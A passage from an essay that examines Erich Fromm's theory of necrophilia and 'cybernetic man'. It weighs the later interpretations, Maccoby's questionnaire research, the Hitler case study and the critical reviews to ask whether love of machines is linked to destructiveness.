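He also compared the type to autistic children, whom psychoanalysts of the time described as clinging to a chair or a toy, unable to relate to a living person, and insistent that everything stay the same. The comparison is outdated, since psychiatrists no longer class autism with schizophrenia or trace it to a failed bond with the mother.

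Fromm also proposed another possible origin of necrophilia in the book. Thorpe (2017), in *Necroculture*, quotes his conjecture about children who never develop warm feelings for their mother as a person. To them she remains a symbol of home, soil, blood or nation, and also of death, so that "her embrace is death, her womb is a tomb". Fromm thought that attraction to such a mother might be one of the earliest roots of necrophilia, or even the root. This explanation suits cybernetic man somewhat better than the anal theory, because it involves a missing relationship rather than greed for possessions. But the fit is still imperfect, because the longing to dissolve into a deadly mother is a powerful emotion and cybernetic man has few strong feelings.

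The likeness to schizophrenia created a further difficulty. Fromm believed that cybernetic man acts destructively, yet he also pointed out that adults with schizophrenia are rarely violent. If coldness and a split between thought and feeling do not make them dangerous, it is not clear why the same traits should make an engineer or an official dangerous. Davis complained that Fromm did not make clear whether the type arises in the anal stage of childhood or in the earlier oral stage, to which analysts traced schizophrenia.

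Davis thought he could clear this up by treating the necrophile as a narcissist. He relied on another psychoanalyst, Hyman Spotnitz, who held that Narcissus withdrew into himself to defend against murderous rage at the world, and that schizophrenic patients turn such rage against themselves. Davis reported that he always found murderous feelings in the schizophrenic patients he analysed. On this view, the unfeeling man is full of rage, which his coldness keeps down. Davis suggested calling the schizoid person, who is cold and withdrawn without being psychotic, "a well-defended necrophilic". Fromm's necrophile would then be a schizoid whose defences are too loose.

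Fromm himself had come close to part of this. In an October 1964 lecture on nationalism, first published in Fromm Forum's *Times of Polycrisis and the Psychosocial* (2026), he described insanity as extreme narcissism. He told his audience that to a very narcissistic speaker "you have absolutely no weight", because only the speaker's own thoughts and feelings are real to him. This description would fit cybernetic man well, but it involves no hidden rage. Someone who gives other people no weight may let them die because he has not really noticed them, which is what Fromm thought had happened in the bombers.

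Davis's theory restores the link with destructiveness but gives machines only a small role. If the rage begins in the first months of life, factories and computers did not cause it, and at most a technical society rewards people who are good at keeping it down. Machines might even help these people by giving them something to deal with that they have no wish to kill. The evidence is also a problem. Davis reasoned that no defence is completely successful, so a careful analysis "will always show" destructive actions in a schizoid person's dealings with others. An analyst who is already certain of this will find such actions, and would probably find them in anybody.

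### The cybernetic religion

Three years later, in *To Have or To Be?*, Fromm linked cybernetic man's devotion to technology with his concept of the marketing character, a person who experiences himself as a commodity and adapts to whatever employers and acquaintances currently want. Fromm called this person's faith the "cybernetic religion".

The idea comes from Fromm's older account of idolatry. Biancoli explains that in idolatry people stop recognising things as their own products and face them as separate and hostile powers. Followers of the cybernetic religion, unlike someone who bows to a statue, do not know that they are worshipping. The religion has no creed, and its followers may call themselves Christians or agnostics, so Fromm inferred it from their conduct.

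According to Fromm, people have used technology to make a second creation in place of God's, and in doing so have made themselves gods. He thought it mattered little whether one described it this way or said that they have made the machine a god and feel godlike by serving it. In either case, he thought, they imagine themselves omnipotent just when they are most helpless. He also saw technology, which had once been creative, turning into a goddess of destruction, like the Indian goddess Kali, to whom men and women were willing to sacrifice themselves and their children. For him, the most compelling proof was that governments kept building nuclear weapons and did almost nothing to prevent an ecological catastrophe.

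The religious version explains much the same evidence more naturally. A worshipper who makes a sacrifice need not enjoy death; he accepts it because he wants something from the god. A government might likewise accept the risk of nuclear war for the sake of power or safety. Idolatry of this kind can lead to a great many deaths without any necrophilia in the original sense. Fromm also wrote that marketing characters neither love nor hate, and people who do not hate are unlikely to have a passion to destroy.

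### Necroculture and artificial intelligence

Later writers have mostly used only one part of Fromm's idea of cybernetic man. Thorpe, a sociologist at the University of California, San Diego, kept the attachment to lifeless things. He uses the word "necroculture" for a capitalist culture in which people hoard such things at the expense of human life and nature. His main example is Richard Matheson's novel *I Am Legend* (1954), whose hero, Neville, has barricaded himself in a Los Angeles house that vampires besiege every night.

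Neville has a generator, a film projector, a full pantry and a car, which is the thing that seems alive in his dead city. Thorpe argues that these possessions comfort him because they are extensions of himself and he owes them nothing. The vampires torment him because they still have so much life. He desires the dead women outside, but when a living woman turns up, he is suspicious of her and does not desire her. Some of the people he kills by day turn out to be infected but living human beings.

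Thorpe supplies what Fromm's own examples lack, a single character in whom love of objects, fear of living people and killing are all connected. But the character, Neville, is fictional, and a novelist can connect traits as he likes. Neville also fits the cybernetic type poorly, because he is frightened, lustful and full of rage, and he hoards. Thorpe builds on the link between hoarding and necrophilia, which Fromm said did not fit the new type. He mentions that the twentieth-century consumer differs from the miserly businessman of the nineteenth, but he treats the difference as a deeper stage of the same alienation. Thorpe traces the trouble to capitalism, whereas Fromm had found the same tendencies in communist countries.

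Thorpe also suggests that audiences may enjoy films about the end of the world because annihilation attracts them rather than because they dread it. The films alone are not enough evidence to decide between these motives. He acknowledges that zombie stories also express deep anxieties.

*Toward a humanized technology* (2026), by three researchers at universities in Dalian and Nanjing, applies Fromm's concept to artificial intelligence most directly. They see a necrophilous orientation behind the belief that advanced weapons or automated systems can solve complicated social problems. They worry that AI weapons that choose and strike targets without a human decision remove the moral shock that normally accompanies killing, so that a society gets used to killing. This extends Fromm's argument about the bomber crews, who knew what they were doing even if they did not feel it. An autonomous weapon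 may strike when nobody is present who could feel anything.

For most of the paper, however, the explanation is emotional numbness, and necrophilia gets little attention. The authors also fear that constant surveillance will make people passive, and that people whose brains are connected to computers by implants will lose track of where they end and the machine begins. These may be real dangers, but the paper mainly describes what technology does to people whether they like it or not, whereas Fromm was describing a passion in people's character. The paper contains no new data and leaves the psychological effects of automated warfare for future research.

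The German psychiatrist and philosopher Thomas Fuchs pointed to narcissism instead. In the Erich Fromm Lecture, Fuchs (2023) spoke of people claiming a godlike power to create artificial intelligence, artificial life or even consciousness. *Narcissistic Depressive Technoscience*, an essay he wrote in English on the same theme for The New Atlantis, attributes the wish for such power to a deep inner emptiness. People try to fill this emptiness with an ideal image of themselves, and look for their reflection "in digital intelligence, in humanoid machines". They then come to see the machine as superior and feel ashamed of having bodies.

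Fuchs gives a reason why someone might want a machine to resemble a human being in particular, which Fromm's remarks on the manlike computer did not. Someone who loves lifeless things could be content with a machine that looks nothing like a person, such as a lathe. Fuchs also describes a feeling of omnipotence that covers helplessness, which is very close to Fromm's cybernetic religion. But in Fuchs's account people see themselves in the machine, and the harm that follows is self-contempt. This argument does not require anyone to be attracted to death.

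Fromm's literary executor, Rainer Funk, has written only briefly on the subject. In *Erich Fromm's Psychological Concept of Humanism*, Funk (2025) lists utopias "fueled by artificial intelligence" among the present threats to humanity and says that they prove to be dystopias on closer psychological examination. In the editorial of the 2026 Fromm Forum, Funk and his fellow editors warn that AI may undermine people's own thinking, feeling and imagining. They attribute current politics to a narcissistic fantasy of greatness into which people escape when they feel powerless, and they do not mention necrophilia. Forty years earlier, the International Erich Fromm Society devoted an annual meeting to "Necrophilia and Technology", where Pongratz first presented his defence of the concept.

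## What evidence links love of machines with destructiveness?

Two of the commentators on Fromm's 1963 pamphlet doubted that he had much evidence for his character types. Jerome Frank called the types "essentially a literary exercise" in a tradition that goes back to the ancient Greek writer Theophrastus, and thought that testing them would take a lot of research. Hans Morgenthau called the argument "a kind of psychological metaphysics".

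Fromm had proposed such research himself, in a footnote that set out six steps. Researchers would first write a "depth questionnaire" that could tell the two orientations apart. They would give it to a stratified sample of Americans, one that represents the different groups in the population, and work out how many people had each orientation or a mixture. Next they would compare the results with people's political attitudes, especially towards war and peace. They would also look for correlations with social status, education, occupation, hobbies, religion and philosophy of life, to see which might cause the orientations. Finally, they would work with pilot groups to learn what makes a person's orientation change.

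The plan was fair, because the comparison with attitudes to war could have produced evidence against Fromm. But it included no test of whether people who love machines are more destructive than others. The closest it came was the word "hobbies", which Fromm left out when he repeated the plan in his 1964 magazine article.

### Maccoby's twelve questions

Michael Maccoby, a psychoanalyst who had studied a Mexican village with Fromm, carried out part of the plan. He and Fromm wrote the questions together and tried them out between 1965 and 1968. *Emotional Attitudes and Political Choices* (Maccoby, 1972) gives the fullest account of the results.

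Few people would admit to loving death, so the questionnaire asked about it indirectly. It asked whether cleanliness is next to godliness, whether it is better for a wife to cook well or keep a neat house, and how many times a year one should visit the graves of loved ones. Other questions concerned the death penalty, the worst evils and greatest virtues, and how much thought people had given to their own burial. Scores could run from 0 to 22, and a high score indicated necrophilia. Someone who would shoot to wound or kill a burglar fleeing with his valuables got three points, and someone who would call the police got one. Only the questions about graves and burial concerned the dead, and together they were worth four of the 22 points. Most of the others were about tidiness, property, punishment and strict morals.

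Anyone could add up these points without having read Fromm, but interpreting the total requires his theory. A high scorer typically believes in cleanliness, thrift and punishing criminals, which shows a love of death only if one already accepts that such beliefs express it.

Maccoby's main evidence was that answers to different questions correlated. He used factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a common pattern behind many answers, and found the pattern he expected in three separate samples. This gives some support to Fromm's claim that scattered traits belong to one character. But Maccoby and Fromm had dropped questions that did not correlate with the rest, keeping twelve that did and that also made theoretical sense. A strict, old-fashioned upbringing could also produce the same pattern.

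One of the questions Maccoby later dropped asked whether a man would be justified in killing himself and his children if communists took over the country. The factor analysis showed that this question did not measure the same thing as the others, perhaps because hardly anyone said yes. Still, a cluster that includes attitudes toward neat houses but not toward such killings looks more like strictness than love of death.

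The results from Harlem show how much Maccoby relied on his own judgement. Black respondents there scored higher on average than whites, which should have meant that they were more necrophilous. Maccoby thought they were probably less so, because they more often chose love and joy of life as the greatest virtues. He attributed their concern with cleanliness to campaigns to become more middle-class, and found that some life-loving people visited the cemetery because it was the only place nearby with trees and flowers. These explanations are sensible, but white respondents may have had equally innocent reasons for liking a clean house, and Maccoby did not correct their scores in the same way.

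### How many necrophiles, and whom did they vote for?

Maccoby's team questioned about 1,200 people and analysed 1,052 of the questionnaires. The respondents were adults in Santa Cruz, mothers in Palo Alto, residents of Harlem and students at the University of Chicago. Fromm had wanted a national sample, and Maccoby acknowledged that he could not generalise from this one with statistical confidence.

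Maccoby judged that ten to fifteen per cent of these people were dominantly necrophilous. He based this figure on his interpretation of the questionnaires, picking out people who seemed deeply attracted to what is dead, for example because they thought about death constantly. He did not take it from the scores, which formed a bell curve with no gap between necrophiles and everyone else. Interviewers noticed that many of the people he picked out lived in joyless homes, often with plastic covers on the furniture.

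In an undated typescript, *The Psychoanalytic Study of the American Public*, Maccoby put the share of extreme cases at no more than ten per cent. Yet he also reported that 80 per cent of the Californians who supported George Wallace, the segregationist candidate for president in 1968, were necrophilic, as were 25 per cent of those who supported Eugene McCarthy, the Democrat who opposed the Vietnam War. He was evidently using the word much more loosely for voters. In the published article he wrote that these McCarthy supporters had "anti-life tendencies" and were not necessarily necrophilic.

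The correlation between love of life and support for McCarthy was 0.42, so the two shared about 18 per cent of their variation. The correlation stayed the same when Maccoby controlled for age and education. High scorers on the necrophilia scale gave priority to winning the war, controlling rioters, strengthening the police and enforcing drug laws. Low scorers wanted to stop the killing in Vietnam and end poverty and racism.

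Some of these correlations are between answers to nearly the same question. The scale gives points for favouring the death penalty and for naming drug-dealing among the worst evils, so it is unsurprising that high scorers wanted more police and tougher drug laws. The result on Vietnam is more informative, because no question on the scale mentioned the war, but ordinary conservatism would also explain it. To rule this out, Maccoby would have had to show that high scorers supported the war more than equally conservative people with lower scores.

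His colleague Rolando Weissmann retested a sample of students after nine months and found that over ninety per cent scored essentially the same. The scale therefore measures something fairly lasting, but that could be political conviction, which usually lasts nine months too. In the published article, Chicago's conservative students leaned towards the anti-life side, but they made up only four per cent of 167 students, or about seven people, which weakens the evidence about politics.

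### The missing question about machines

None of the twelve questions measured attraction to machines, although Maccoby's definition of necrophilia included an attraction to what is "mechanized". The closest was a question about how upset people would be to find a scratch on their new car. Maccoby included it because he had observed that people with strong anti-life tendencies get very upset when their property is damaged. The answers might not reflect love of machines, because someone could be furious about a scratch after saving for years to buy the car, and a man who loves engines might not care about it.

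Maccoby came close to acknowledging the problem when he discussed why men under thirty scored as more life-loving than older men. One of his explanations was that the questions missed necrophilia in the young. Young men seldom visit cemeteries, he wrote, and their attraction to death might appear instead in a fascination with machines and weapons and in fantasies of sexual conquest. If so, many of Fromm's gadget men would have scored as life-loving. The scale may also have missed cybernetic man, because white respondents who had been to college scored as more life-loving than those who had not, and Fromm's unfeeling intellectual is likely to have a degree.

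Television is the only machine whose use Maccoby compared with the scores. *Biophilia-Necrophilia and Television* (Maccoby, 1969) describes a survey of 500 mothers in Palo Alto. Of those who tended towards necrophilia, 61 per cent watched eight hours a week or more, compared with 27 per cent of the more life-loving women. Maccoby found the link among women with and without a college education. But long hours of viewing are not evidence of a love of machines, still less of destructiveness, because people watch television for the programmes. Maccoby himself asked whether these women were simply lonelier.

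Maccoby's evidence for the link between gadgets and killing came from fiction. He cited Norman Mailer's novel *Why Are We in Vietnam?*, the James Bond stories and the television series *Mission: Impossible*, in which "dead-faced people" use complicated electronics to kill their enemies. Writers and audiences in the 1960s clearly found the combination exciting, but this does not show whether people who enjoy electronics are more willing than others to kill.

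### Later scales

Ray and Lovejoy (1984), in *Attitude Toward the Environment as a Special Case*, gave a revised version of Maccoby's scale to 157 young Australians who were students, members of groups for unemployed youth, or activists in the two main conservative parties. The revised scale was reasonably consistent, with a reliability of 0.78 out of 1. Love of life correlated with concern for the environment, as Fromm's theory would predict, but the correlation was only 0.27, which accounts for about seven per cent of the differences between people.

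The conservatives turned out to love life as much as the others did, which Ray and Lovejoy called "a rather strong rebuff" to Fromm and Maccoby. The result counts against Maccoby's findings about voters, but less against Fromm, who saw necrophilia in both communist and capitalist countries. Maccoby had also described conservatives with a deep love of life and radicals who wanted to destroy. He had warned, too, that a question might work in only one culture and for only a few years. The warning is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because researchers can always blame a disappointing result on the questions.

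A quarter of a century later, Adler (2010) noted in a thesis at the University of Leicester that Fromm's theory of biophilia remained largely untested. Adler ran ten studies. The first six built a new scale, and the next three tested how well it predicted, for example, online behaviour and care for the environment. In the last, participants played a game in which Adler could reward them for cooperating. People who scored higher on biophilia were less aggressive, which fits Fromm's account, but they were less cooperative too. Rewarding cooperation made people more aggressive and lowered their biophilia, the reverse of what Adler took Fromm to predict.

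Adler suggested that frustration might explain the result. A short game is also a poor imitation of the social change Fromm had in mind, and players may cooperate to beat somebody. Even so, this was the only experiment of the three projects, and its main result went against the theory. Neither Adler nor the Australian researchers set out to test whether people who love machines are more destructive.

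### Hitler as a case

Fromm's most detailed evidence about a single person is his long study of Adolf Hitler in *The Anatomy of Human Destructiveness*. He never met Hitler, so he worked from documents and other people's memories. For the early years he relied mainly on the historians Bradley F. Smith and Werner Maser. For the later years he also drew on conversations and correspondence with Albert Speer, Hitler's architect and armaments minister. Speer had known Hitler well, but he had served twenty years in prison for his part in the regime and had good reason to present Hitler as a man with a strange power over others.

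The British psychiatrist Anthony Storr summarised Fromm's explanation of Hitler when he reviewed the book for The Washington Post in November 1973. Fromm applied his conjecture about the deadly mother, suggesting that Hitler remained fixed on a fantasy mother because he never formed a warm attachment to his own. In this account, Hitler was already narcissistic and paranoid, and his repeated failures as a young man in Vienna made him feel like an outcast and turned him into a man bent on revenge.

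Storr admired Fromm's attention to Hitler's years in Vienna, because most psychological biographies cover only the family. Readers can also check this part of the explanation, since records show where Hitler lived and what he failed at. The fantasy mother is much harder to check, because nobody can observe her and Fromm inferred her largely from the destructiveness she is supposed to explain.

Fromm had also reached his conclusion long before he wrote the study. In 1963 he was already arguing, based on the last days of the war, that Hitler's deepest satisfaction lay in total destruction, including that of the German people and himself. But the destruction alone does not show that Hitler had wanted it all along. A leader who would rather see his country destroyed than surrender may be driven by pride, revenge, or a belief that a defeated people deserves to perish.

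Fromm repeated a story from the First World War in which a soldier saw Hitler standing as if in a trance, staring at a decayed corpse and unwilling to move away. Fromm admitted that the story was "not proven" but said that it "makes good sense". It makes sense only to someone who already believes that Hitler was a necrophile, so it cannot be evidence that he was. Even if the story is true, Hitler might have been staring out of shock.

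Hindsight affects the rest of the biography too. Many young men have had distant mothers, failed at their chosen careers and nursed grudges without becoming murderers. Testing the explanation would require describing a number of childhoods without knowing how the lives turned out, then seeing whether Fromm's theory could pick out the people who became destructive. The biography covers only one life, whose outcome was already known, so it can illustrate the theory but can't provide that test.

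Fromm's case study of Hitler adds very little evidence about machines. In Storr's summary, Fromm explains Hitler through his mother, his narcissism and his humiliations, and this explanation doesn't depend on machines. Hitler also belongs to the older, violent type of necrophile, so Fromm could be right about him and still be wrong about cybernetic man.

### The reviewers' verdicts

Storr called the book "a major book from the pen of a major writer" and valued Fromm's understanding of cold and cruel people. He accepted that Hitler was necrophilous as Fromm defined the word, but doubted that psychoanalysis needed another technical term. He also thought that malignant and defensive aggression are less distinct than Fromm admitted. In Storr's view, everyone begins life helpless in the hands of stronger people, which makes power over others attractive later on, and the greatest such power is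 that of life and death. His explanation is as speculative as Fromm's, but it doesn't depend on a special character type or an industrial society.

Time's *Fromm on Aggression* described the portraits of Stalin, Himmler and Hitler as "chilling" and raised no objection to the evidence behind them. The reviewer was less persuaded by Fromm's picture of peaceful early hunters, which he needed to show that malignant aggression grew with civilisation. Time also found some of his premises as sweeping as his proposals for replacing the whole social system.

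The political theorist Kenneth Minogue was much harsher in *Dr Fromm's Attempt at a Cure*, a July 1974 review in the magazine *Encounter*. He thought that Fromm's character types explained nothing. Fromm wrote that a miser saves because he is driven to save, which Minogue compared to the old joke that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power. Minogue also mocked the evidence that Himmler was a sadist, which included a story that Himmler talked at a fellow railway passenger for six hours, and wrote that by this test he had met quite a few sadists himself.

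The charge of circularity is serious, but it does not rule out every theory of character. A character type explains something if it lets us predict behaviour that we did not use to identify it. Maccoby attempted this, whatever the faults of his work, when he tried to predict views on Vietnam from views on housekeeping. None of the studies described here tested whether a love of machines predicts cruelty in the same way.

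Minogue also asked whether Fromm's definition of necrophilia would include nurses and civil engineers, since it mentions both sickness and the mechanical. This objection is less fair, because the definition refers to an "exclusive" interest in the mechanical. His argument that Fromm presented moral judgements as medical ones is stronger. Fromm held that people who share a pathology do not experience it as one, and Minogue asked how anybody could then recognise a pathology.

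In *Partisan Review*, the historian Paul Robinson (1974) asked why Fromm didn't just call necrophilia destructiveness, if it had nothing to do with sex. He made the same complaint about "anality", which in Fromm's chapters on Himmler and Hitler meant little more than orderliness and pedantry. Robinson's wording would have made the gap in the evidence easier to see, because "destructive people love machines" is plainly a claim that needs checking, while "necrophiles love machines" sounds like a finding about one kind of person.

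Fromm's defenders answered demands for numerical evidence in different ways. Pongratz later asked only that the theory be coherent, while Maccoby considered questionnaires rather crude. Maccoby thought psychoanalysis was the best way to study necrophilia, because an analyst knows the patient closely and hears his dreams. He quoted a passage from *The Heart of Man* in which Fromm reported that necrophilous people often dream of murder, blood, corpses and skulls, and sometimes of men who turn into machines or act like them. This is the closest Fromm came to clinical evidence that the same people's minds link machines with death. But the passage gives no numbers, and Fromm acknowledged that other people occasionally have such dreams. A dream about people turning into machines may also be a nightmare, which would suggest that the dreamer fears machines.
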